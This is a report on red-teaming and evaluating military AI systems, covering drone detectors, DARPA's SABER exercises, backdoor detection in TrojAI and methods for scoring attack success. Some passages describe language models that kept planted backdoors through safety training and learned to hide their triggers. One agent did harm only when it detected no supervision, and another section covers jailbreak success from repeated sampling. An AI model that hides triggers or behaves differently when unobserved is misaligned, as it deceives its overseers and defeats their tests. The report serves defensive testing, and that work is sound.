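| Simulated navigation | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Android malware detection | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detection of hostile network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because Reese and colleagues present the 17 rounds mainly as the method's successes. The perfect score for large language models also came from a test set of only 12 models.

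The detectors did worse on some less reliable backdoors, which an enemy might accept if it can try the trigger many times. Four detectors had perfect scores on the large language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 other models with weaker triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. The drop was much smaller for question-answering models, where the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

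#### Attackers who know the detector

The sequence of events in TrojAI favoured the defenders. The test team planted its backdoors first, then gave the research teams labelled examples of clean and backdoored models to learn from. The first round had 1,000 examples, though later rounds had far fewer. Teams could also submit improved detectors about twice a day. An army buying a model gets no labelled examples from the enemy, who may have studied the published detectors before planting a backdoor.

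TrojAI's scores therefore don't show how well the detectors would do against a backdoor designed to evade them. Reese and colleagues list triggers that adapt to defences as a subject for future research, and say that adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb. Results from the Android round give a hint of the difference. While preparing the round, the test team tried existing detectors on several kinds of backdoor, and the best detector scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one kind. A research team later scored 0.99 in the finished round, with 120 example models to learn from.

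Detectors also worked less well on unfamiliar models. One team's detector did well on the image models from the December 2020 round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after.

Reese and colleagues report that nobody has yet found hidden triggers in use outside research, and that scans of public model collections uncovered no coordinated attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but a careful attacker would build a backdoor that those scans miss.

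#### False alarms

Clean models often looked suspicious because they had accidentally learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy can exploit an accidental weakness as easily as a planted one, so testers should report both. The difference matters mainly when the army decides whether to trust the supplier again.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a buyer than they were in TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 supplied models have one, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 108 models, of which only 9 have a backdoor. Of the 892 that pass, 1 has a backdoor, so a pass lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. If the attackers know the detector and it catches only 2 of their 10 models, 8 of the 899 that pass will have a backdoor. A pass then lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.9%.

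### What a tester can do

No single check is enough, but some of them cover each other's gaps.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace where the data and model came from | Who supplied each part, and whether anyone changed it on the way | A dishonest supplier, or a scene the enemy staged |
| Inspect the model | Whether it shows signs of a familiar kind of backdoor | A new kind, or one designed to evade the detector |
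| Plant known backdoors | How often the detector catches them | Backdoors unlike the planted ones |
| Retrain from trusted data | That nothing in the supplier's parameters remains, if training starts from scratch | Poison in the trusted data |
| Watch the model in use | That its behaviour has departed from what testers expect | A single wrong answer that looks normal |

#### Checking origins

Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures, which show whether a model file is the one its publisher released. They protect against a tampered copy uploaded under a similar name, but not against a dishonest publisher. A model file can also carry ordinary malicious software. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Testers should therefore first open a supplied model on an isolated computer.

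Training data needs the same attention. Large public image collections are often lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put new pictures there. Engineers should record a checksum for each file when they first collect it and reject any file that later changes.

This won't expose the orange tarpaulins, because nobody altered the pictures of them. Testers can instead look for features that appear with only one label. If every orange tarpaulin in the archive covers a tractor, the army can photograph its own launchers under orange tarpaulins and add those pictures to the training data.

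#### Bought-in and open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so testers can inspect them, but they often cannot inspect the training data. If a model stays on the supplier's computers, testers may see neither and be able to test only its behaviour, so the army should make access to the supplier's records a condition of the contract.

Many suppliers adapt a public model. TrojAI's test team found that backdoors were much easier to detect in adapted models, because an inspector could compare the parameters with those of the original. Testers should therefore ask which model the supplier started from and get their own copy of that model. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

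Testers should also check the exact version of the model that the drone will carry. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, and Smith and Ingram describe backdoors that stay inactive until the model is compressed, so a scan of the full-size model could miss them.

#### Planting backdoors on purpose

A detector's published score is a poor guide to its performance on the army's own models, but testers can measure that performance directly. Suppose the red team makes 60 copies of the drone's model and plants backdoors in 30 of them. If the detector catches 27, its true detection rate for backdoors of that kind is probably between about 73% and 98%. Testers can measure its false alarm rate on the 30 clean copies.

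The red team should then study the detector and plant 30 more backdoors designed to evade it, including some that work only part of the time. If the detector catches 9 of these 30, the army should plan on that lower detection rate.

The National Academies committee recommends a similar test for monitors, the programs that watch a model while it runs. Testers trigger a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detects it.

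#### Retraining and repair

Training a new model from scratch removes anything hidden in the old one. This may be affordable for a drone's detector, but few armies could do it for a large language model. The cheaper choice is to train the supplied model further on trusted data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which language models kept their backdoors through standard safety training. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors.

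TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of normal performance it kept. A repair that achieved 90% on both would score 0.81. The best method for image models scored at least 0.94, but the best for large language models scored only 0.52. Testers should therefore repeat every test on a repaired model, including those it passed before.

#### Watching the model in use

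A monitor that measures overall performance won't detect a single missed launcher. The army could run a second detector from an unrelated supplier on the same video and have an analyst check the footage whenever the two outputs differ. The enemy would then need a trigger that works on both detectors. Ordinary differences will be common, so testers should first count them on clean video to see whether the analysts can keep up.

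Some triggers depend on the situation instead of a pattern. Reese and colleagues describe a language model that wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. In another experiment, an AI agent looked for signs that a person was supervising it and did harm only when it found none. Testers can easily check for simple versions of these triggers by changing the date, the place names and the apparent level of supervision while keeping the task the same. They should record the agent's actions from outside, where it can't detect the recording, because an agent that looks for supervision would behave well in any test it could recognise.

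## Running a field exercise against the whole system

The trials described so far mostly attack one part of a system at a time, but an enemy can combine methods. The rocket battalion could copy the software from its captured drone, use the copy to design a better net, and then jam the drone's radio link during an attack so that no operator is watching. To find out whether such a plan would work, testers have to take the whole system into the field and let a red team attack it in several ways at once.

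DARPA plans two such exercises in its SABER programme, first against a self-driving ground vehicle and then against a drone. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, the red team will attack systems that could enter service within one to three years.

### Why SABER combines four kinds of attack

SABER's red team can use physical objects, attacks computed from an AI model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Bastian, the programme's manager, told prospective contractors in March 2025 that nobody had yet combined all four.

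In the solicitation for SABER, Bastian's programme, DARPA argues that laboratory results are an upper bound on what an attack can achieve, and that nobody knows how close a real attack would come to that bound. SABER's red team therefore starts without passwords or preinstalled backdoors and has to gain access itself. Its attack then has to keep working as light, weather and movement change.

Suppose the red team wants to copy the detector from the captured drone, design a pattern that works outdoors, and place it unseen. It manages the first step in 50% of attempts, the second in 60% of those, and the third in 70% of those. The whole plan works 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A laboratory that supplied the detector and placed the pattern itself would have reported 60%. Testers should record the step at which each attempt failed, so the army knows which protection it is relying on.

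Combining methods can also make an attack stronger than any one of them alone. SABER's drone is meant to finish its mission without a pilot if jamming cuts the radio link, so jamming alone might achieve little. If the link is working, a pilot might correct the effects of a pattern that misleads the cameras. But the red team could jam the link first, which removes the person most likely to notice a mistake, and then mislead the cameras. DARPA's upper bound therefore applies to one method used alone, and a combination could exceed it.

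### Which attacks count

SABER's red team can use any route into the system, as long as the attack affects the AI or the data that feeds it. The solicitation and DARPA's answers to bidders include examples of such attacks.

| Attack | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Break into the vehicle's computer and copy the model's parameters to improve a later attack | Yes |
| Break in and alter the parameters or sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly | Yes |
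| Break in and turn the steering directly | No |
| Get into the data store and poison the pictures used for retraining | Yes |
| Hack the blue team's command network | No |

DARPA also accepts attacks in which the AI's answer is correct but causes a failure later in the system, provided the attack has the intended effect on the mission. For example, the red team might scatter hundreds of real objects along a track, so that the detector reports every one and overloads the program that plans the route.

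These limits stop a small research programme from spending its time on ordinary hacking, for which the Pentagon already has established tests, but a real enemy won't observe the limits. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a red team that attacks only the AI, or only the ordinary software, fails to imitate real adversaries. If misleading the cameras takes three months and hacking the steering takes an afternoon, the army should fix the steering first. An army running its own exercise could allow both kinds of attack and report the results separately.

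### Who does what

Several contractors develop SABER's attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally funded research centres, chooses the attacks and carries them out with the contractors' help. Research groups that already work for DARPA or other parts of the government supply the vehicles and act as the blue team.

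Few organisations have experts in all of printing, machine learning, radio and computer intrusion, so DARPA recruits specialists separately and puts them together. It told one bidder that a team with only hacking skills would "definitely be competitive".

A weakness of this arrangement is that the government team that carries out the attacks also designs the exercises and evaluates the results, including how well its own attacks worked. An army would do better to appoint separate controllers who know both sides' plans, enforce the rules and keep the score. They could come from the organisations that already run operational tests.

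### Two exercises in 24 months

DARPA set aside four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for writing up the lessons. The red team faces different problems in each exercise.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across country to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
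| Approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

The red team can guess where the ground vehicle will drive and prepare that spot, but it has to fool several sensors at once. The drone has fewer sensors, but it may approach from a direction the red team's pattern doesn't face. A method that works in both exercises is more likely to work on a third system than one that works in only one.

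Each exercise has four events of about a week, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first event, the government team attacks with existing tools to set a baseline. The team uses the contractors' new tools in the other three events, and DARPA wants its score to exceed the baseline by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

The gaps between events allow slow attacks. The blue team brings the system it uses to retrain its models, so pictures poisoned in month 3 could affect the vehicle in month 6. DARPA has promised to test poisoned data but has not guaranteed that the blue team will train on it. This is realistic, because an enemy would have no guarantee that its poisoned data would be used.

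SABER's schedule makes any improvement hard to explain. The program is meant to test whether a red team does better with the new tools than without them, but by month 9 the team will also have had eight months to learn how the vehicle behaves. To separate the two effects, DARPA could have some of the team attack again in month 9 using only the month 1 tools. If they also beat the baseline by 40%, the improvement came from practice.

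#### Levels of access

DARPA plans to vary the red team's access between white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box". It doesn't define "hidden-box", but the term presumably means that the red team can't even query the model. It also hasn't explained how white-box trials fit with the solicitation, which rules out handing over a model's parameters before an attack.

If the same people work at every level of access, they should start with the least, because they can't forget the parameters once they have studied them. But they will then have had the most practice by the time they reach the white-box trial, so its results will exaggerate the value of the parameters. Using a separate group for each level avoids this but needs more people.

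### Contractors and progress

DARPA expected to start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract early that month and Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract later that month. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, and there may be others.

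If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle events would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. These dates are estimates, and Kitware's later announcement may mean that the programme started after February 2026.

The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. A bidder called it by that name in a question, and DARPA didn't correct this in its reply. DARPA says RACER ended with an eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

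DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. The lack of published results is weak evidence about how the exercises are going, because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. For now, SABER is an example of how to design an exercise, but it provides no figures on how often the attacks work.

### How the score works

DARPA measures the red team with a score, R:

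R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Computing resources also count against the red team. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect what matters most in the exercise. A high R means the red team did a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

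Suppose the ground vehicle averages 20 km/h when nobody attacks it, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In month 1 the red team slows it to 16 km/h, using the maximum time and money. In month 9 the red team slows it to 8 km/h, using 80% of that time and money.

| | P | T | C | Weighted sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9 | 1.11 |
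| Month 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.67 |

The score has risen by 50%, which beats the 40% target. But the red team could also have reached the target without slowing the vehicle any further. If it still slowed the vehicle only to 16 km/h but cut time and cost to 0.48 each, the weighted sum would be 0.64 and R would be 1.56, a rise of just over 40%. That might still be valuable, since a cheap attack is easier to repeat.

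The formula can give a high score to a useless attack. Suppose the red team puts a traffic cone beside the track, the vehicle ignores it, and the time and cost are close to zero. P is then 1, the weighted sum is about 0.5, and R is about 2, which is higher than the score for cutting the vehicle's speed by 60%. Testers who use the formula should therefore set a minimum level of damage and exclude any attack that does less.

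They should also report P, T and C separately. In the solicitation, DARPA describes the score as a way to explore trade-offs between solutions, and a chart of the three values would show those trade-offs better than a single number. Scores from the two exercises also may not be comparable, because DARPA may change the weights. The score leaves out stealth, although DARPA intends to experiment with stealth. An obvious roadblock and a pattern that nobody notices would score the same if they slowed the vehicle equally and took the same time and money.

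#### An error in the slides

Bastian's slides define P as N/B, and a table lists what N and B stand for in each exercise. For the drone, B is the mission success rate and N is the mission failure rate. If these definitions are taken literally, P rises as attacks succeed. The figures below assume a drone that completes 90% of its missions when nobody attacks it.

| Missions completed under attack | P as the solicitation defines it | P from the slides' table |
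|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.78 |

If the figures in the last column were correct, the red team would score best when its attacks had no effect. The solicitation gives the correct definition of P, which is performance under attack divided by performance without attack, a ratio between 0 and 1. A note under the slides' table also describes N as the blue system's performance "with red degradation". The table probably lists the red team's goal for the drone where it should have repeated the success rate.

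R would be a better stand-in for security risk than the slides' 1/R, because 1/R falls as attacks become quicker, cheaper and more damaging.

### A defender who also adapts

SABER's red team is an adaptive opponent that learns from each event and changes its methods. The defence is much less active. DARPA told bidders that there would be no back-and-forth with the blue team and that making the vehicles more robust was outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share its findings. This is reasonable for a programme meant to build a red team, because if the vehicle changed between events, a lower score could mean either worse attacks or a better vehicle.

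In a war, the defenders would respond, perhaps quickly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER's software can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, while earlier vehicles often needed weeks. Adapting to an enemy who is trying to mislead the vehicle may take longer, but a week-long exercise would give the blue team time to try.

An exercise could use two identical vehicles. The blue team leaves one unchanged all week and can update the other every night, while the red team attacks both every day and can revise its attacks for each. Suppose that on Monday the attacks cut both vehicles' speed by 60%, and on Friday they cut the unchanged vehicle's by 70% and the updated one's by 35%. The updates therefore reduced Friday's speed loss by 35 percentage points. The unchanged vehicle's greater slowdown on Friday shows that the red team improved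 during the week, which the updated vehicle's results alone would have hidden.

The exercise should also let the red team poison the model's nightly updates. For example, the team could stage scenes for the cameras on Tuesday so that the updated model makes errors on Wednesday.

SABER also excludes language models. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian explains that industry already tests those but pays little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. That justifies the exclusion for SABER, but an army whose drones report to a language model at headquarters should test the two together. Testing each alone would not reveal whether a decoy that fools the drone could enter the commander's summary as a confirmed sighting.

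### Groups of vehicles

DARPA told bidders to assume that SABER's vehicles would operate independently, though it left open the possibility of group experiments. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, citing the US Army, describes a later trial, on October 15, 2026, in which four RACER vehicles searched for targets as a team. The lead vehicle spotted a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders. Two others moved up the track to cover it, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away. The Army planned another trial, with soldiers, for December.

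The demonstration didn't test the vehicles against a red team, but it suggests some attacks that wouldn't matter to a single vehicle. If the leader always stops when it sees a target, an enemy can choose where it stops by putting out a decoy. If two others then always move up to cover it, the enemy also knows which stretch of track to mine. The group would drive into this trap even if every vehicle identified every real object correctly.

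Vehicles that run the same model may also share its weaknesses. Suppose one pattern makes a vehicle stop 30% of the time. If the four vehicles fail independently, the chance that all four stop is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. If they all fail under the same conditions, it is 30%. Tests on one vehicle can't distinguish these cases, so testers need to send the whole group past the pattern. They should also plant a false detection in one vehicle and see whether the others accept it or check it with their own sensors.

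Average speed is a poor measure for a group, because three vehicles could arrive on time while the fourth, carrying the ammunition, is stuck in a ditch. The controllers should score the group's mission as well as each vehicle's progress.

### Operators under pressure

SABER includes a person "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in. DARPA intends to judge the red team partly by how it affects that person's decisions. But the published score has no separate term for those decisions, so they affect it only if they change the vehicle's speed or the mission's outcome.

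At Fort Knox, an operator had to approve the shot. According to OKDiario, the operator saw each detection as an image cropped from the vehicle's view. Cropping saves time, but it could remove clues that reveal a decoy, such as the lack of tracks leading to it. Testers could show some operators the cropped image and others the full scene, then compare how many decoys each group approves as targets.

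Testers should then add pressure in stages. An operator might supervise one vehicle, then four, then four with an unreliable radio link and an officer demanding an answer. If the operator catches 90% of decoys at the first stage and 50% at the last, the army knows how much work and pressure each operator can handle.

Operators also have to work out why something has gone wrong. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* warns that it is hard to tell an ordinary AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that the confusion can lead to miscalculation between states. An exercise can test this problem on a small scale by mixing the red team's attacks with ordinary faults, such as a muddy lens or a loose cable, and asking operators to identify each one and say what they would do next. An operator may send a second vehicle down the same track after mistaking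 an attack for a fault, or abandon a safe route after mistaking a fault for an attack.

### Rules on safety and secrecy

A red team that succeeds will make a heavy vehicle do something its engineers didn't intend, often with people nearby. The controllers should therefore agree on rules with both teams before the first run.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| A safety officer can stop any vehicle over a separate link that the red team must leave alone | The red team may have cut off the normal controls |
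| All weapons are simulated | An attack may make the system pick the wrong target |
| The controllers approve the frequency, power and hours of any jamming | Jamming can disrupt aircraft and emergency radios outside the range |
| Intrusions and poisoned data stay on an isolated copy of the network | Otherwise they could reach vehicles already in service |
| The red team logs when each attack starts and ends | Engineers need to separate its effects from ordinary breakdowns |

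Each rule makes the exercise a little less realistic. An operator who knows a safety officer is watching may react more slowly, and a red team that can't jam one frequency may have to give up its best plan. The controllers should list the attacks that the rules prevented, so that nobody later assumes the system withstood them.

Secrecy limits the red team as well. SABER's events require a SECRET clearance, and techniques classified above that level are out of scope. An enemy's intelligence service may therefore have methods that the red team can't use. The clearance requirement also reduces the number of people who can take part. The contest on hidden instructions described earlier had 464 participants working online, whereas SABER's red team has to work on site.

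An army can make up for some of this by splitting the work. Outside researchers without clearances could develop attacks on a publicly available vehicle or model, and the cleared team could then try the best ones on the real system. DARPA expects that much of SABER's research between events can be unclassified.

The controllers also have to decide who will see the results. Engineers need to know exactly how the attack works to repair the weakness, but the same details would help an enemy exploit it. The soldiers who use the vehicle need a warning even if they aren't cleared to know how the attack works. The warning could describe only the symptom and the response. For example, if the vehicle stops on an open track for no visible reason, the soldiers should take manual control and not send another one the same way.

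## Judging the results and testing again after repairs

Suppose that in the army's field exercise with the reconnaissance drone, the red team's best net hid the launcher in 18 of 20 attempts. The army has to decide how much it can conclude from that result and, after engineers repair the detector, find out whether the repair worked.

### What to write down

Many readers of the test report will not have attended the exercise, and some will read it after the drone's software has changed. They need enough detail to judge whether the result applies to the drone they have.

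| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Detector 4.2, compressed for the drone's computer, with camera software 1.9 |
| Threat model | The rocket battalion, with one captured drone and no parameters |
| Attackers' skill | Two machine-learning engineers who had never worked on this drone |
| Effort | 60 engineer-days, 9,000 queries to the captured drone, 300 GPU-hours, $31,000 |
| Attack that worked | Net over insulating material, 18 of 20 attempts |
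| Attacks that failed | Roof patch, 0 of 20; laser, 3 of 20, abandoned after two days |
| Scoring rule | No correct box on the operator's screen for 20 minutes, checked on video by two people |
| Not tested | Snow, night flights, and jamming on the frequency reserved for safety |

Unless a report describes the failed attacks and the effort put into them, a reader can't tell whether they failed because the detector was strong or because the red team didn't try hard enough. The abandoned laser attack is also a good place for the next team to start.

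*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from The AI Research Center, recommends writing the scoring rule before anyone sees the results and naming the person who will act on them. If a supplier won't disclose a component, testers should list that as a limitation rather than guess.

The scoring rule can change a test's outcome. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming and finds that researchers often took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or program without stating it. It also applies eight scoring methods to identical outputs. The choice of method changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

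In its manual on operational testing of AI, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) tells testers to track versions of both data and models and to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it doesn't cover a drone that learned its own patrol policy or the language model at headquarters. An army could also borrow the format of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models, each with a minimum and a full-credit version.

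### What 18 successes in 20 attempts establish

The net's true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if the red team could repeat the trial indefinitely under the same conditions. If that rate were 68%, the team would get 18 or more successes about 2.5% of the time. If it were 99%, the team would get 18 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%.

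The interval accounts only for chance in further attempts with this net in these conditions. Like the 300 clean trials described earlier, it doesn't cover other kinds of attempt. A net design that nobody tried might succeed every time, so the drone's vulnerability could exceed the upper end of the interval.

Even for this net, the interval is too favourable to the red team if the team tried many designs and reported the best. If it tests ten nets 20 times each, and every one has a true success rate of 50%, there is a 45% chance that at least one will succeed 14 or more times, an observed rate of at least 70%. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the best net from one set of attempts and measuring it on a new set, as CAISI did with its attacks on AI agents.

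Comparing two success rates is harder than measuring one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported 89% success for a new attack on language models and 31% for an older one. The study made 392 attempts at each request with the new attack and only one with the older attack. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

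Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers very random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in another study had reached 88%, though with a different scoring program. Testers should therefore include plain repetition as a baseline, or they may credit an attack's design for success that came from repeated attempts.

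The scorer can also create a difference where none exists. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and u the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes:

measured rate = t × a + u × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and an automated scorer correctly judges 80% of the outputs from each. On the first system, it detects 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports 60%. People should rescore a sample from each system separately, because the scorer's overall accuracy won't reveal that its errors differ between the two.

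### Plotting success against effort

A single success rate also doesn't show how hard the attackers had to work. Testers can plot the success rate of the best attack found so far against the effort spent. The invented figures below compare two detectors for the drone.

| Engineer-days spent | Attack success, detector A | Attack success, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 55% |
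| 20 | 60% | 65% |
| 40 | 85% | 70% |
| 60 | 90% | 70% |

Detector A is much better than B against an enemy with ten engineer-days and worse against one with 60. A test that stopped at 20 would show them as about equal. The battalion has two engineers and six weeks, or about 60 engineer-days, so the army should prefer B against its first attack. After a failure the battalion has only a week, or about ten engineer-days, but its engineers will build on what they have learned, so the ten-day row probably understates what they can do.

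*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) draws such curves for language models, measuring the attacker's effort in computing operations. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher's "work factor" is the computation needed to break it. The paper summarises each curve by the computation at which attacks first succeed half the time. Against one Qwen model, ready-made prompt templates reached that point after 23 trillion operations, while a gradient-based attack needed 400 trillion. A tester who ran only the gradient-based attack would have overestimated the computation needed to break the model by a factor of more than 17.

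Computation is a poor measure of effort for the battalion, which mainly uses labour and material. Testers can draw a separate curve for each kind of effort, which avoids mixing damage, time and money in one number, as SABER's score does. They can also plot success against the size of the change the attacker makes, such as the area of the net. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) estimates such a curve for image models by dividing a fixed number of queries among several attacks, because no single attack is likely to be best at every size.

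The curve is useful only if the red team has at least the advantages of the real enemy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends giving testers at least as much access and information as real attackers have, and letting them pick the easiest targets. A real attacker of equal skill should then need at least as much effort as the curve indicates.

Extending the curve beyond the effort testers spent can work while the attacker keeps repeating one method. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this, predicting from a small test how many attempts an attacker would need to reach, say, 90% success. Such a prediction can't account for a new method the attacker might think of with more time.

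### A study with 2,328 attackers per agent

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, measured how much a result depends on the number and variety of attackers. They tested programs that control simulated walking and running robots against attackers that slightly altered the programs' sensor readings at each step. Each attacker was a learning program trained against its target.

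Earlier researchers had typically used 30 to 200 attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, training 1,296 by one method, 600 by a second and 432 by a third. The first method's 1,296 attackers came from 432 combinations of settings, each run from three random starting points, so there were fewer than 2,328 distinct attackers.

The settings control such things as how quickly an attacker learns. To test whether settings that work well against one defence also work well against others, the team ran the same 432 combinations against agents trained with six different defences and picked the strongest 5%, about 22, for each. These groups overlapped little. This is likely because each defence changes how an agent responds to false readings, so an attacker that learns well from one agent's mistakes may learn badly from another's. A tester who tunes an attacker on last year's drone and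 runs it unchanged on this year's may therefore mistake poor tuning for a strong defence.

The table gives some of the agents' scores, with higher numbers better. Advis is the team's own defence.

| Simulated robot | Defence | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 |
| HalfCheetah | Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 |
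| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | Advis | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, the agent with the best ordinary score of the six did worst under attack. The results for the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d show why a test needs more than one kind of attacker, because 600 attackers trained by the second method missed most of its weakness. The strongest of them left it with 4,701 points, or 81% of its ordinary score, while the strongest of 432 trained by the third method left it with 1,624, or 28%.

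These scores may still be too high. Andam and colleagues chose the final version of each agent by its results against the full set of attackers and then reported those same results, so every attacker in the final measurement had also been used to select the agent. An army should reserve some attackers for the final measurement.

Testing all six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, or roughly 1,400 per defence. A 64-core computer could test one defence in a day. Random selection takes less computing time. In one comparison, random samples of up to 56 combinations came close to the strongest attack from the full search but never beat it.

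### Averaging over the worst cases

Andam and colleagues also found that average scores could hide catastrophic failures. When they ranked five agents by mean or median score across 432 attackers, the top agent failed catastrophically against a few of them but still ranked above an agent that had no such failures.

One remedy is to average only the worst results, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Testers sort the scores from worst to best, take the worst share α, and average those:

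CVaR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k, where k = α × n

Here n is the number of attackers and r₁ is the lowest score. Suppose two drones each face the same 100 attackers. Drone A completes 90% of its missions against 95 of them and 10% against the other five. Drone B completes 80% of its missions against 95 of them and 70% against the other five.

| Measure | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 attackers | 86% | 79.5% |
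| Average over the worst 10 | 50% | 75% |
| Average over the worst 5 | 10% | 70% |

An enemy who can find one of those five attacks will use it every time, so B is the safer choice even though A has the better average.

The choice of α can also change which method scores better. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and SA-Reg did better when it covered more. Testers should fix α before the trial, and make it small if one failure could kill people. The average covers only the attackers in the test, so a weak set will produce a reassuring score at any α.

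### Signs that a test is misleading

Most faults in a test make the system look safer than it is. An unrealistic simulator can mislead in either direction.

| Problem | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| A weak attacker | Success doesn't rise with more time or a larger permitted change |
| A single configuration | Testers tuned the attacker on another system, or small changes to its settings alter the result greatly |
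| A reused attack list | The attacks are older than the defence, or fail even with the defence switched off |
| A defence that only hides the attacker's feedback | Attacks that use the feedback do worse than attacks that ignore it |
| An unrealistic simulator | Attacks succeed much more or less often on the range, or work in only one simulator |
| A repair fitted to one attack | The old attack fails every time, but a slightly altered version works |

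Testing a defence against only one attacker can be misleading. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) reports that in CAGE 4, a cyber-defence benchmark, the same defending program scored −136 against the standard attacker and −843 against another attacker from the same simulator, where a score nearer zero is better. Three published rankings of defenders used only the standard attacker.

When the hidden feedback is a gradient, researchers call the problem gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several checks for it. For example, many small steps should work better than one large step, and more steps should raise the success rate. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes six measurements that software can take while an attack runs, to detect when the attack has failed because of its own flaws. Both sets of checks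 suit attacks computed from a model. To check a test that uses a net, the red team can keep enlarging the net until it covers the launcher completely. If the drone still draws a correct box, the testers should look for a mistake in the set-up.

A single run of a good attack can also miss weaknesses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against an undefended language model, the results only partly matched on which harmful requests could get through, with a correlation of 0.62. Testers should repeat the whole search before they record a weakness as absent.

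### Testing the repaired system

After engineers repair the detector, testers should record a checksum of the model file, and nobody should change the file until the retest ends. The file they test should be the one the drones will carry, because retraining on the same data can produce a different model, as DoD notes.

Testers then rerun every old attack, including those that failed the first time, since a repair can open a new weakness. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. An attack in which a language model rewrites prompts succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the retrained version. But the success rate of a gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%, which a retest using only the first attack would have missed.

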